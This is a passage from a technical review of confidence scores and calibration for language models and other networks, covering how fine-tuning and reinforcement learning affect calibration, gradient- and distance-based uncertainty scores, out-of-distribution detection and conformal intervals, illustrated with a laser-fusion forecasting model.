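Accuracy and the ECE of the average score add up to between 0.93 and 0.96 in every row. The average confidence was therefore probably around 0.95 for all five models, although one was wrong 9% of the time and another about half the time. On SQL queries, where accuracy was between 0.21 and 0.45, the ECE of the average score rose to between 0.53 and 0.75.

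For Gemini-2.5-Pro, choosing by ECE would favor the average score, which ranks programs barely better than chance. The worst-token score ranks them much better, but it is far too low because almost any long program contains an uncertain token. Rescaling could correct the worst-token score's level but wouldn't improve the average score's ranking.

The paper's own method, functional entropy, is a version of semantic entropy for code. It samples ten extra programs, then uses additional calls to a language model to group the ones the model judges to behave the same. On the Python problems, its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 and its ECE was 0.04 to 0.15, without any rescaling.

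Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tested smaller open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The correlation between a program's mean token entropy and whether it passed its tests was −0.42 for Llama-3.2-3B, −0.23 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and −0.22 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Programs with higher entropy failed more often, as expected, but the correlations are weak. A score called P(True) did much better for two of the three models, but the paper defines it as the share of sampled programs that pass the real tests, so it depends on the results it is meant to predict.

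The team also had the models rewrite programs that a probe of the models' hidden states had marked as uncertain. On the HumanEval benchmark, this lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points. The reported changes are all multiples of 1/31, which suggests that the test set had 31 problems and that rewriting lost one to three correct programs. This is weak evidence that rewriting does harm, but it gives no reason to think rewriting helps.

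### Correcting entropy with a trained head

A correction that uses more than one number can improve ranking as well as calibration. *ALIEN* (Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues, 2025) trains one for text classifiers, such as a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It copies the classifier's final layer, so the copy's output is at first identical to the original's. It then trains the copy so that the normalized entropy of its output is high where the classifier was wrong and low where it was right. The original layer still chooses the label, so accuracy doesn't change.

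The loss has three terms:

L = prediction loss + α (U − U₀)² + β ‖θ − θ₀‖²

U is the new entropy, U₀ is the original, and θ and θ₀ are the copy's current and initial weights. The prediction loss is −ln U for a wrong answer and −ln(1 − U) for a right one. If the classifier makes a mistake with an entropy of 0.2, the prediction loss is 1.61. Raising the entropy to 0.6 would lower the loss to 0.51 and, with α = 1, add a penalty of 0.16. The head often has more weights than there are labeled examples, and the penalties stop it from memorizing those few thousand examples.

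ALIEN had the highest AUROC in 32 of the 35 combinations of seven datasets and five models. For Llama 2 7B on film reviews, its AUROC was 0.887, compared with 0.835 for entropy. A rising function of entropy could not have produced this gain, but ALIEN uses the whole hidden state and can give different scores to two texts with the same original entropy. Its scores also correlated more strongly than plain entropy with disagreement among five separately trained models, a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

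The calibration result is less persuasive. The average ECE was 8.4 percentage points for ALIEN, 12.6 for entropy and 9.4 for the probability of the top label. But ALIEN was trained on labeled errors, while the other two scores were used without adjustment. The comparison doesn't include entropy recalibrated on the same labels with Platt scaling or isotonic regression, which might have closed the gap.

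ALIEN also adds few parameters because classifiers have few labels. It added fewer than 100,000 to Llama 2 7B. Copying the final layer that Llama 3 8B uses to write text would add more than 500 million, because that layer has 4,096 numbers for each of about 128,000 tokens. Zabolotnyi and colleagues tested ALIEN on labeling names within sentences, with AUROCs of about 0.9, but not on free text.

### Fine-tuning

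Each of these repairs applies to one version of a model, and further training can change both how confident the model is and how it ranks answers by confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, question answering and mathematics, and compared twelve confidence scores before and after. Of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, 112 got worse and 104 got better. The paper measures how much quality improves as a user discards uncertain answers. This depends on how the score ranks answers, though the paper calls the change one in calibration.

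The even split is probably an artifact. In the main table, the changes for average token probability and average token entropy are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign in all 18 combinations of model and task. For the small model BART on question answering, for example, they are +0.626 and −0.638. High probability and low entropy usually pick out the same answers, so both scores should have improved together. High entropy most likely counted as high confidence in the analysis. Average token probability, whose sign is not in doubt, improved in 13 of the 18 combinations.

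The size of the changes matters more than their number, because the measure, on which 1 is perfect, could fall by as much as 0.29 between one pass through the training data and the next. A user who fine-tunes a model therefore can't assume that a confidence score tested on the original model still works.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found a large benefit from fine-tuning. For classification, they scored confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all allowed labels. For open questions, they used P(True), calculated as the probability of "Yes" divided by the total probability of "Yes" and "No". Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct lowered the average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. The training data covered the same seven tasks and included examples of judging answers, so the fine-tuning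 was partly direct training in calibration on familiar data.

### Reinforcement learning and preference training

Xie and colleagues also trained the same model with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both made its confidence less reliable. A small case shows why the training objective matters. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and B is right otherwise, and the model can't tell which questions are which. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the average of −ln p for the right answer:

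−0.7 ln p(A) − 0.3 ln(1 − p(A))

This is lowest at p(A) = 0.7, the true frequency. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer maximizes

0.7 p(A) + 0.3 (1 − p(A)) = 0.3 + 0.4 p(A)

which is highest at p(A) = 1. The best policy is always to answer A, and a model that has learned it will give A a probability of 1 while being wrong 30% of the time.

Training from human preferences usually adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. Maximizing this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, two answers might have original probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the first answer's reward is higher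 by 1 and β is 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and its probability becomes 0.95, regardless of how often it is correct.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described a base model that was well calibrated on exam questions and became less so after post-training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues later sampled answers to open-ended questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* and found that base models were well calibrated on the meaning of their answers as well as on the next token.

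Reinforcement learning worsened calibration in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO. On questions from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its standard deviation fell from about 0.08 to 0.03. Accuracy also improved, but the paper's measure of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Scores bunched near 1 may still be useful if training preserved their order, because rescaling could then spread them out again.

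*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* traces the overconfidence to the tokens that state a decision, as the tests on word problems did. These tokens merely extract the decision from the preceding reasoning, so their probabilities carry no information about confidence. Adjusting those probabilities during training reduced the ECE by up to 9 percentage points while keeping the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a training method that avoids GRPO's loss of calibration on Qwen2.5-Math models and matches or exceeds GRPO's accuracy.

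But reinforcement learning doesn't always make models overconfident. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of chance outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the predictions overconfident, while two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated ones. GRPO caused overconfidence because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of answers to the same question, and removing that step fixed the problem. These models were predicting probabilities, not choosing answers, so the result doesn't contradict the example with A and B. Calibration depends at least as much on whether training rewards accurate probabilities or just right answers as on whether it uses reinforcement learning.

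### Attributions and gradients

Gradients can also be used for calibration during training. *Calibration Meets Explanation* (Li, Hu and Chen, 2022) proposes CME, a method for text classifiers. CME computes each token's attribution by multiplying the attention the token receives by the gradient of the output with respect to that attention. It assumes that no token should have a high attribution when the model has no good evidence for any label. For each example, CME multiplies the overall size of the attributions by the model's confidence. If a misclassified example has a larger product than a correctly classified one in the same batch, CME adds the squared difference to the loss. For example, if the product is 0.72 for the misclassified example and 0.40 for the correctly classified one, the penalty is 0.10.

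The table shows the ECE in percentage points for BERT, an older language model, on test data from the same sources as the training data. The tasks are judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), spotting duplicate questions (QQP) and choosing a likely continuation (SWAG).

| Training | SNLI | QQP | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.54 | 2.71 | 2.49 |
| CME | 1.11 | 1.66 | 1.16 |
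| Ordinary, then temperature scaling | 1.14 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| CME, then temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

CME roughly halves the calibration error, but so does fitting a single temperature. When a second model, RoBERTa, is included, temperature scaling alone did at least as well as CME alone in five of six cases. Combining the two reduced the error further in five of the six, though by less than half a percentage point in most. CME's penalty also includes the model's confidence, so some of the benefit may come from discouraging confident mistakes. Testing a version without the attributions would settle this, but the main comparisons don't include one. CME uses gradients only during training, and the confidence it reports afterwards is the ordinary probability of the top label.

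*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2025) provides the best calibration evidence for a score that uses gradients at test time. For each token of an answer, its method, CCPS, finds the direction in which changing the final hidden state would most quickly make that token less likely. It moves the state in that direction in five steps and records what happens, including how far the state must move before another token becomes the most likely. A small classifier turns these measurements into a probability that the answer is correct.

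On four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and three versions of the MMLU exam questions, CCPS had an ECE about 55% lower than the strongest earlier method, a Brier score 21% lower and an AUROC 6 percentage points higher. The AUROC improvement is more informative, because a classifier trained on answers labeled correct or incorrect should be reasonably calibrated whatever its inputs are. But the CCPS classifier's inputs also include the original token probabilities and entropy, so we can't tell from the main results how much the gradients contributed.

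For most other gradient scores, including the squared gradient norm and SemGrad, the main published results are AUROCs, which don't measure calibration. A user could apply Platt scaling or isotonic regression to a gradient norm, and with enough labeled answers the ECE would probably become small. The user would have to fit the curve separately for each model, because the relation between gradient norm and correctness can reverse from one model to another. Where the AUROC is 0.52, as for the squared norm on TriviaQA, the fitted curve would be almost flat, and every answer would get a confidence close to the model's overall accuracy.

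The same procedure could convert the Confidence Scanner's score into an expected error in volts. The fusion team could fit a decreasing step function that maps the score to the absolute error on held-out shots, so that a score of −0.53 would correspond to an average error of, say, 0.004 volts. If the score contains no information about the error, the fitted function would be nearly flat given enough shots, and every forecast would get nearly the same expected error.

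## Why do these scores fail outside the training distribution?

A curve that turns a score into a probability is based on past answers, so it works only if new inputs resemble the old ones and similar inputs still lead to the same outcomes. Either condition can fail on its own. A model trained on news might receive a legal contract, which is an unfamiliar input. Or someone might ask it "Who is the prime minister?" the day after a change of government, when the question is familiar but the right answer has changed.

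The probability of seeing an input x with an outcome y is p(x) × p(y|x). Unfamiliar inputs reflect a change in p(x), and different outcomes for the same input reflect a change in p(y|x). Researchers often call both changes "out-of-distribution", although inspecting an input can reveal that it is unfamiliar but not that its usual outcome has changed.

### Familiar inputs with changed outcomes

LPI-LLM's worst forecast among the ten test shots was for shot 80937. Its X-ray signal peaked below 0.15 volts, while most shots with comparable laser input peaked between 0.25 and 0.5. Chen and colleagues call the shot out-of-distribution and suggest that the model had too little training data to predict it accurately. But by their description, the laser pulse was ordinary and only the resulting X-ray signal was unusual.

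Suppose two shots have exactly the same input, but one peaks at 0.40 volts and the other at 0.14. LPI-LLM performs the same computation for both, so the forecasts, hidden states, entropies and saliencies are identical, and so is the Confidence Scanner's score. If the forecast is 0.40, it is right for the first shot and off by 0.26 volts for the second. No other formula could give the two shots different scores, because every quantity it could use is the same for both. Real inputs are never exactly alike, but if the model's internal states are nearly the same, most scores will be too.

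At best, a score here can reflect how often such pulses go wrong. If one in ten produces a weak signal, a good method gives all ten the same, slightly lower score. These scores would be well calibrated but wouldn't help a physicist find the weak pulse.

Whether more data would help depends on why the signal was weak. If the cause was a difference the dataset records, such as the target's size or the type of phase plate (an optic that smooths the laser beam), a model given that information could learn from more shots to tell the two cases apart. The uncertainty would then be epistemic, which fits Chen and colleagues' explanation. If the cause was something nobody recorded, such as a flaw in the target, more shots would only show how often it happens, and the uncertainty would be aleatoric for this model. One shot isn't enough to determine which kind of cause was responsible, or even whether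 the relationship between laser and X-rays had changed or the shot was just a rare result of the old one.

The paper plots the laser intensity, the measured signal and the forecast for this failure, but not the confidence score. Another figure plots the score for four of the ten test shots, but the text doesn't identify them, so shot 80937 may or may not be included. Its score would be the most useful one to show. An unusually low score would suggest that the input contained some sign of the problem, while an ordinary score would mean that the Confidence Scanner missed the model's largest error.

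A lasting change causes more errors than a single unusual shot. If the X-ray detector lost 60% of its sensitivity, a signal of 0.40 volts would read 0.16 volts from then on. The forecasts and their scores would not change, but the errors would grow. Similarly, a language model's entropy on the question about the prime minister is the same the day before the change of government and the day after.

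### Confidence far from the data

A network doesn't necessarily become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of classifier, built from ReLU functions, becomes more confident when almost any input is scaled up far enough. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. Scaling up the input eventually leads into a region that extends forever, where each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing.

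Suppose a classifier has two classes whose logits in the outermost region are x and 0.5x, and its training data end at x = 2. The gap between the logits there is 1, which gives the favored class a probability of 0.73 and an entropy of 0.58 nats. At x = 10 the gap is 5, the probability is 0.993 and the entropy is 0.04 nats. At x = 20 the probability is 0.99995. Confidence therefore approaches 1 as inputs move further from the training data. Temperature scaling can't prevent this. With T = 2, the classifier reaches the same confidence at twice the value of x, so the probability is 0.993 at x = 20 instead of x = 10.

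This behavior depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues contrast it with that of radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of functions that peak at the training examples and decay with distance. Far from all the examples, these functions are close to zero, so the logits are too, and each class gets about the same probability.

One attempted fix for ordinary networks was to add noise images to the training data and penalize confident predictions on them. A stronger version searched around each noise image for the variation on which the network was most confident, and trained on that. Confidence fell on noise and on images from unrelated datasets, while the error rate on the original task stayed similar. This fix requires retraining, and it relies on unfamiliar inputs in actual use being similar enough to the noise.

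The theorem applies only if inputs can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values can't. Language models fit its assumptions even less well, because they read a fixed vocabulary and most rescale their hidden states at every layer, which keeps the logits bounded. The theorem explains how confidence can rise where there is no training data, but experiments are needed to find out whether language models are confident on unfamiliar text.

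### Unfamiliar text

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested perplexity as a confidence score for summaries and translations. Perplexity rises with the average of −ln p over the tokens the model produces. The researchers trained a summarization model on BBC news articles, then measured how well perplexity separated BBC articles from other texts.

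Perplexity detected unfamiliar texts fairly well when they were very different from the training data, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.91 for forum threads, chat conversations and Reddit stories. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC was 0.424, so the unfamiliar articles tended to get lower perplexity than the familiar ones. This may be partly because the model often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that it could probably produce with high confidence. Familiar phrasing also lowers the perplexity of invented citations and refusals.

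The results for translation were worse. For a model trained on a standard English–French collection, perplexity had AUROCs of about 0.35 for detecting medical texts, software texts and film subtitles as out-of-distribution. An alarm based on perplexity would have gone off more often for text like the training data than for these texts.

Perplexity also correlated less with quality outside the training distribution. Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four sources and compared the ratings with perplexity using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The correlation was 0.256 on BBC articles and 0.068 on chat conversations. With 100 summaries the sampling error is about 0.07, so perplexity may have carried no information about the quality of the conversation summaries. The correlation fell less for translation.

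These were small models by current standards. The closest evidence on larger ones is Mason and Anand's test, in which entropy separated answerable from unanswerable prompts better than chance. That isn't quite the same problem, because an unanswerable question can still be written in familiar language. Xia (2026), in *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, found that confidence estimates for large language models are often unstable when the prompt changes and respond too little when the meaning of the answer changes. Changing only the prompt template may therefore be enough of a shift to make a score unreliable.

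### Gradients as an alarm

Gradients seem well suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, because training changes a network most on examples it hasn't yet learned. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* applies this idea to pictures. The right label for a new picture is unknown, so the method uses an artificial label that marks every class as correct. It then computes the gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the network would have to change to produce that label. For a familiar picture, the network already has suitable features and only needs to connect them to the artificial label. An unfamiliar picture would also require new features, so its gradients should be larger.

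A small detector takes as input the squared gradient lengths from the different parts of the network. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the detector's AUROC for spotting pictures of house numbers was 0.998, compared with 0.883 for the classifier's highest class probability. It also detected noisy or blurred photographs with AUROCs above 0.99, even when the noise or blur was mild, but its AUROC on traffic signs with mild noise was 0.50. The detector had trained on samples of the unfamiliar pictures, so the high AUROCs are not evidence that it would detect kinds of pictures it had not trained on.

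*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* starts from the opposite expectation. Its score, GradNorm, should be larger for familiar pictures because the network's predictions for them are usually confident, and therefore far from the uniform distribution used as the label.

*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* explains how such different intuitions can both lead to working detectors. Last-layer gradient scores can measure the spread of the prediction in different ways. With C classes, GradNorm's measure is

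Σ |1/C − p_k|

and the paper proposes another score, ExGrad, whose measure is

Σ p_k (1 − p_k)

ExGrad averages the gradient's length over labels drawn from the network's predicted distribution. For the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, GradNorm's measure is 1.13 and ExGrad's is 0.19. For 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, GradNorm's is 0.33 and ExGrad's is 0.63. The more confident prediction has a higher GradNorm value but a lower ExGrad value, so whether a large gradient indicates a familiar input depends on the label used to compute it.

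The paper then tested whether the gradients were needed, using six pairings of three picture datasets. GradNorm's average AUROC was 0.906 at best, and ExGrad's was 0.926. The two spread measures alone, which need no gradient, averaged 0.935 and 0.933. The gradients therefore added nothing, but the gaps are too small compared with the variation between pairings to show that they do harm. Including gradients from the whole network instead of just the last layer also made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar pictures stand out because the network would have to learn new features.

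The GradNorm and ExGrad tests used a single number per image and no training on unfamiliar examples, so a trained detector might still learn more from the gradients of separate layers. But the results give reason to doubt simple gradient norms in language models. If the norm mostly measures how spread out the token probabilities are, it will tend to fail on the same unfamiliar texts as perplexity.

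### Removing the most important features

Gradients can also help choose which parts of an input to test. In *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Jha, Raj and colleagues proposed a score that needs neither training data nor labeled examples. They noticed that wrong decisions on strange pictures often depend on a few features. When they put a sticker designed to fool the classifier on a picture of a sailing boat, the network classified it as a banana. Hiding the 4% of the picture with the highest attribution often restored the boat label. Hiding the same share of the original picture didn't change its correct label.

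The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution A_j for each feature x_j, for example with integrated gradients.
2. Give each feature a probability proportional to |A_j / x_j|.
3. Make many copies of the input, using these probabilities to choose which features to reset to a baseline such as black.
4. Report the fraction of copies that keep the original label.

If three pixels have values of 1, 1 and 0.5 and attributions of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the ratios of attribution to value are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The program therefore changes the first pixel three times as often as either of the others. If 85 of 100 copies keep the label, the confidence is 0.85.

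The ratio A_j / x_j estimates how sensitive the output is to a feature, even where the gradient vanishes. In the earlier saturation example, the gradient at x = 2 is zero but the attribution is 1, so the ratio is 0.5.

Jha and colleagues tested the score on a classifier of handwritten digits. They rotated the digits by 0 to 50 degrees, sometimes adding a background picture, and both accuracy and confidence fell as the angle increased. They then showed the classifier pictures of clothing and of letters in unusual fonts. Confidence was above 0.85 for 70% of ordinary digits, 19% of the clothing pictures and 26% of the letters.

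The score clearly responds to unfamiliar pictures, but it doesn't reliably screen them out. If a user accepted everything above 0.85 from an equal mix of digits and clothing pictures, 21% of the accepted pictures would be clothing. The same threshold would reject 30% of the ordinary digits, although classifiers usually get nearly all of those right. The clothing pictures that pass are ones to which the network gives the same wrong label even when pixels are hidden, so hiding pixels can't expose the error. Plain gradients did worse than integrated gradients as the attribution method.

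### Unfamiliar is not the same as uncertain

Grünefeld and colleagues reject testing their gradient score by whether it detects unfamiliar inputs, because the score estimates how much plausible parameter settings disagree, not how far an input is from the training data. They give the example of a linear classifier, which can't have high epistemic uncertainty far from its decision boundary, however distant the input is from the training examples.

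A one-parameter classifier shows why these scores fail outside the training distribution. Suppose it gives a class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), and the data leave two plausible values of w, 1 and 1.5. At x = 1, these values give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.82. At x = 10, both give more than 0.9999, even if every training example lay below x = 2. The squared gradient of the probability with respect to w, taken at w = 1, falls from 0.039 at x = 1 to about 0.0000002 at x = 10, which correctly reflects how closely the two probabilities agree there.

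This is a fair defense of the squared gradient norm as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but users can't rely on it for a warning, because a low score is reassuring only as far as the model's assumptions hold. In the example, the probability keeps rising with x under every plausible setting. If the true probability falls again beyond x = 5, all these settings give wrong predictions with high confidence at x = 10, and the score stays low because they agree.

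### Moving a calibrator to a new domain

Another approach is to train a second model, a calibrator, to predict when the first one is wrong. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) did this for a question-answering model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They applied the model to three new datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that often need several steps of reasoning) and SQuAD-Adv, which adds a misleading sentence to each passage.

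The calibrator uses attributions computed without gradients. A program hides different combinations of words, records how the model's prediction changes, and fits a linear formula that gives each word a weight. It then adds up the weights by type of word, such as proper nouns in the question. If the names in the question have little weight, for instance, the model's answer may be less reliable. A standard classifier is trained on these totals and some simpler features, using 500 labeled answers.

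The table shows the area under a curve that plots the quality of the accepted answers as a user accepts more of them in order of confidence. An answer's quality is its word overlap with the reference, and a larger area is better.

| Tested on | Model's own probability | Calibrator from SQuAD-Adv | Calibrator from TriviaQA | Calibrator from HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 83.9 | 69.3 | 68.8 |
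| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 71.4 | 77.0 | 78.2 |

A calibrator tested on the dataset it was trained on always beats the model's own probability. It keeps part of that gain when moved between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but moving it to or from SQuAD-Adv makes it worse than using no calibrator. The calibrator with the largest gain on its own training dataset, 13 points, also did the most harm on other datasets, probably because it had learned to recognize one particular trick.

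Ye and Durrett got better results by training the calibrator on a mixture of ordinary SQuAD questions and one new dataset, then testing it on SQuAD mixed with a different new dataset. With SQuAD-Adv in training and HotpotQA in the test, the calibrator scored 91.9, compared with 87.5 for the model's own probability. This test is easier in one respect, because the model is much more accurate on SQuAD than on the other datasets, so a calibrator can do well partly by recognizing SQuAD questions.

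Evidence from 2026 also suggests that learned detectors generalize poorly. Grünefeld and colleagues' classifier did no better than guessing on a new language model. Xia studied related classifiers, which predict whether a person or a machine wrote a text. These can be accurate on text like their training data, but their performance dropped sharply with new prompts, language models or subjects. The drops were associated with changes in surface features such as verb tense and pronoun frequency. A calibrator that learns from the style of an answer could fail for the same reason.

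### Measuring distance from the training data

The most direct way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to compare them with familiar ones. Ren and colleagues average a text's hidden states into one vector z, then measure how far it lies from the vectors of the training texts, whose mean is μ and whose covariance matrix is Σ:

distance = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training texts vary little. If two components have variances of 1 and 0.01, a deviation of 1 in the first component adds 1 to the distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 100.

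A text can also be far from the training data because it is unusual in general. The team therefore also measures the text's distance to a broad sample of web text and subtracts this from its distance to the training data. A document at a distance of 50 from the news articles and 20 from the web sample scores 30 and counts as unfamiliar. If its distance from the web sample were 80 instead, it would score −30 and count as familiar.

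This relative distance, computed on the model's summaries, had an AUROC of 0.958 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 0.424 for perplexity. It adds almost no computation to text generation, but it requires examples from the training distribution. The experiments used 10,000 training texts for summarization and 100,000 for translation, plus equally large background samples.

Distance and perplexity were complementary. Among BBC articles, distance barely correlated with summary quality (at most 0.053, against 0.256 for perplexity). Across all four rated sources combined, distance had the higher correlation, at 0.385 against 0.300. Adding the two percentile ranks gave a correlation of 0.415.

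Using distance measures to predict errors assumes that unfamiliar texts produce unusual hidden states, and that unusual hidden states go with errors. The first assumption failed for legal texts. Every distance measure detected them with an AUROC of about 0.5 or lower, perhaps because legal texts share many words with the translation model's training data. But the model translated legal texts better than texts from the other outside sources, so failing to flag them did little harm. A score that flags unfamiliar inputs can differ from one that flags errors, and here a user would want the one that flags errors.

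LPI-LLM has too few training shots for the formula. Its hidden states have 4,096 components, but the hidden states from 80 shots vary in at most 79 directions, so their covariance matrix can't be inverted. The team could instead measure how far a new laser pulse is from the most similar pulses in the training set. Even a perfect distance measure would probably fail to flag shot 80937, because its laser pulse was ordinary.

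### Collecting fresh labels

A user can detect a change in accuracy only by checking new answers. Suppose 80% of answers at some confidence level used to be right, but only 10 of the latest 20 are. If accuracy were still 80%, a result this low would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The user can then refit the curve on recent answers. This assumes that the next answers will resemble the recent ones, so the user has to choose between a small recent sample and a larger but older one. With 100 answers, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

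A small labeled sample can still help. On SQuAD-Adv, Ye and Durrett's calibrator scored 78.7 with 100 labeled answers and 83.9 with 500, compared with 70.9 for the model's own probability. Someone with access to the model's weights may do better by training the model itself on the new labels. With 500 examples, this method scored 92.7 on SQuAD-Adv and 82.5 on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA it scored 77.6, slightly below the calibrator's 78.7.

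### Conformal intervals

For numerical forecasts, conformal prediction uses past errors to build an interval with a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the true value. In the simplest version, a program sorts the absolute errors on n held-out cases from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. The interval for a new forecast is the forecast plus or minus that error. It contains the true value at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, provided that the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order.

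With LPI-LLM's ten validation shots, the position is 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the program would use the largest error. If that error were 0.10 volts at the peak, a forecast of 0.40 would get an interval from 0.30 to 0.50. Shot 80937 would fall outside it, which the guarantee allows for up to one shot in ten. However, the team had already used these shots to choose the model's settings, so the shots aren't exchangeable with new ones, and intervals based on them would probably be too narrow.

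If only the mix of inputs has changed, weighting the old errors can restore the coverage. Suppose long laser pulses made up 10% of the old shots and make up 50% of the new ones. Each old error on a long pulse gets a weight of 5, and each old error on a short pulse gets a weight of 0.56. The method requires knowing how the mix has changed and having old errors for every kind of input that now occurs. It also assumes that each kind of pulse still leads to the same outcomes.

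When outcomes change, an adaptive version can widen the intervals after each miss and narrow them after each success. Over a long series, this keeps coverage close to the target without assuming that the data stay the same. But it needs the true value after every forecast, and it can't adjust in time for the first forecasts after a change.
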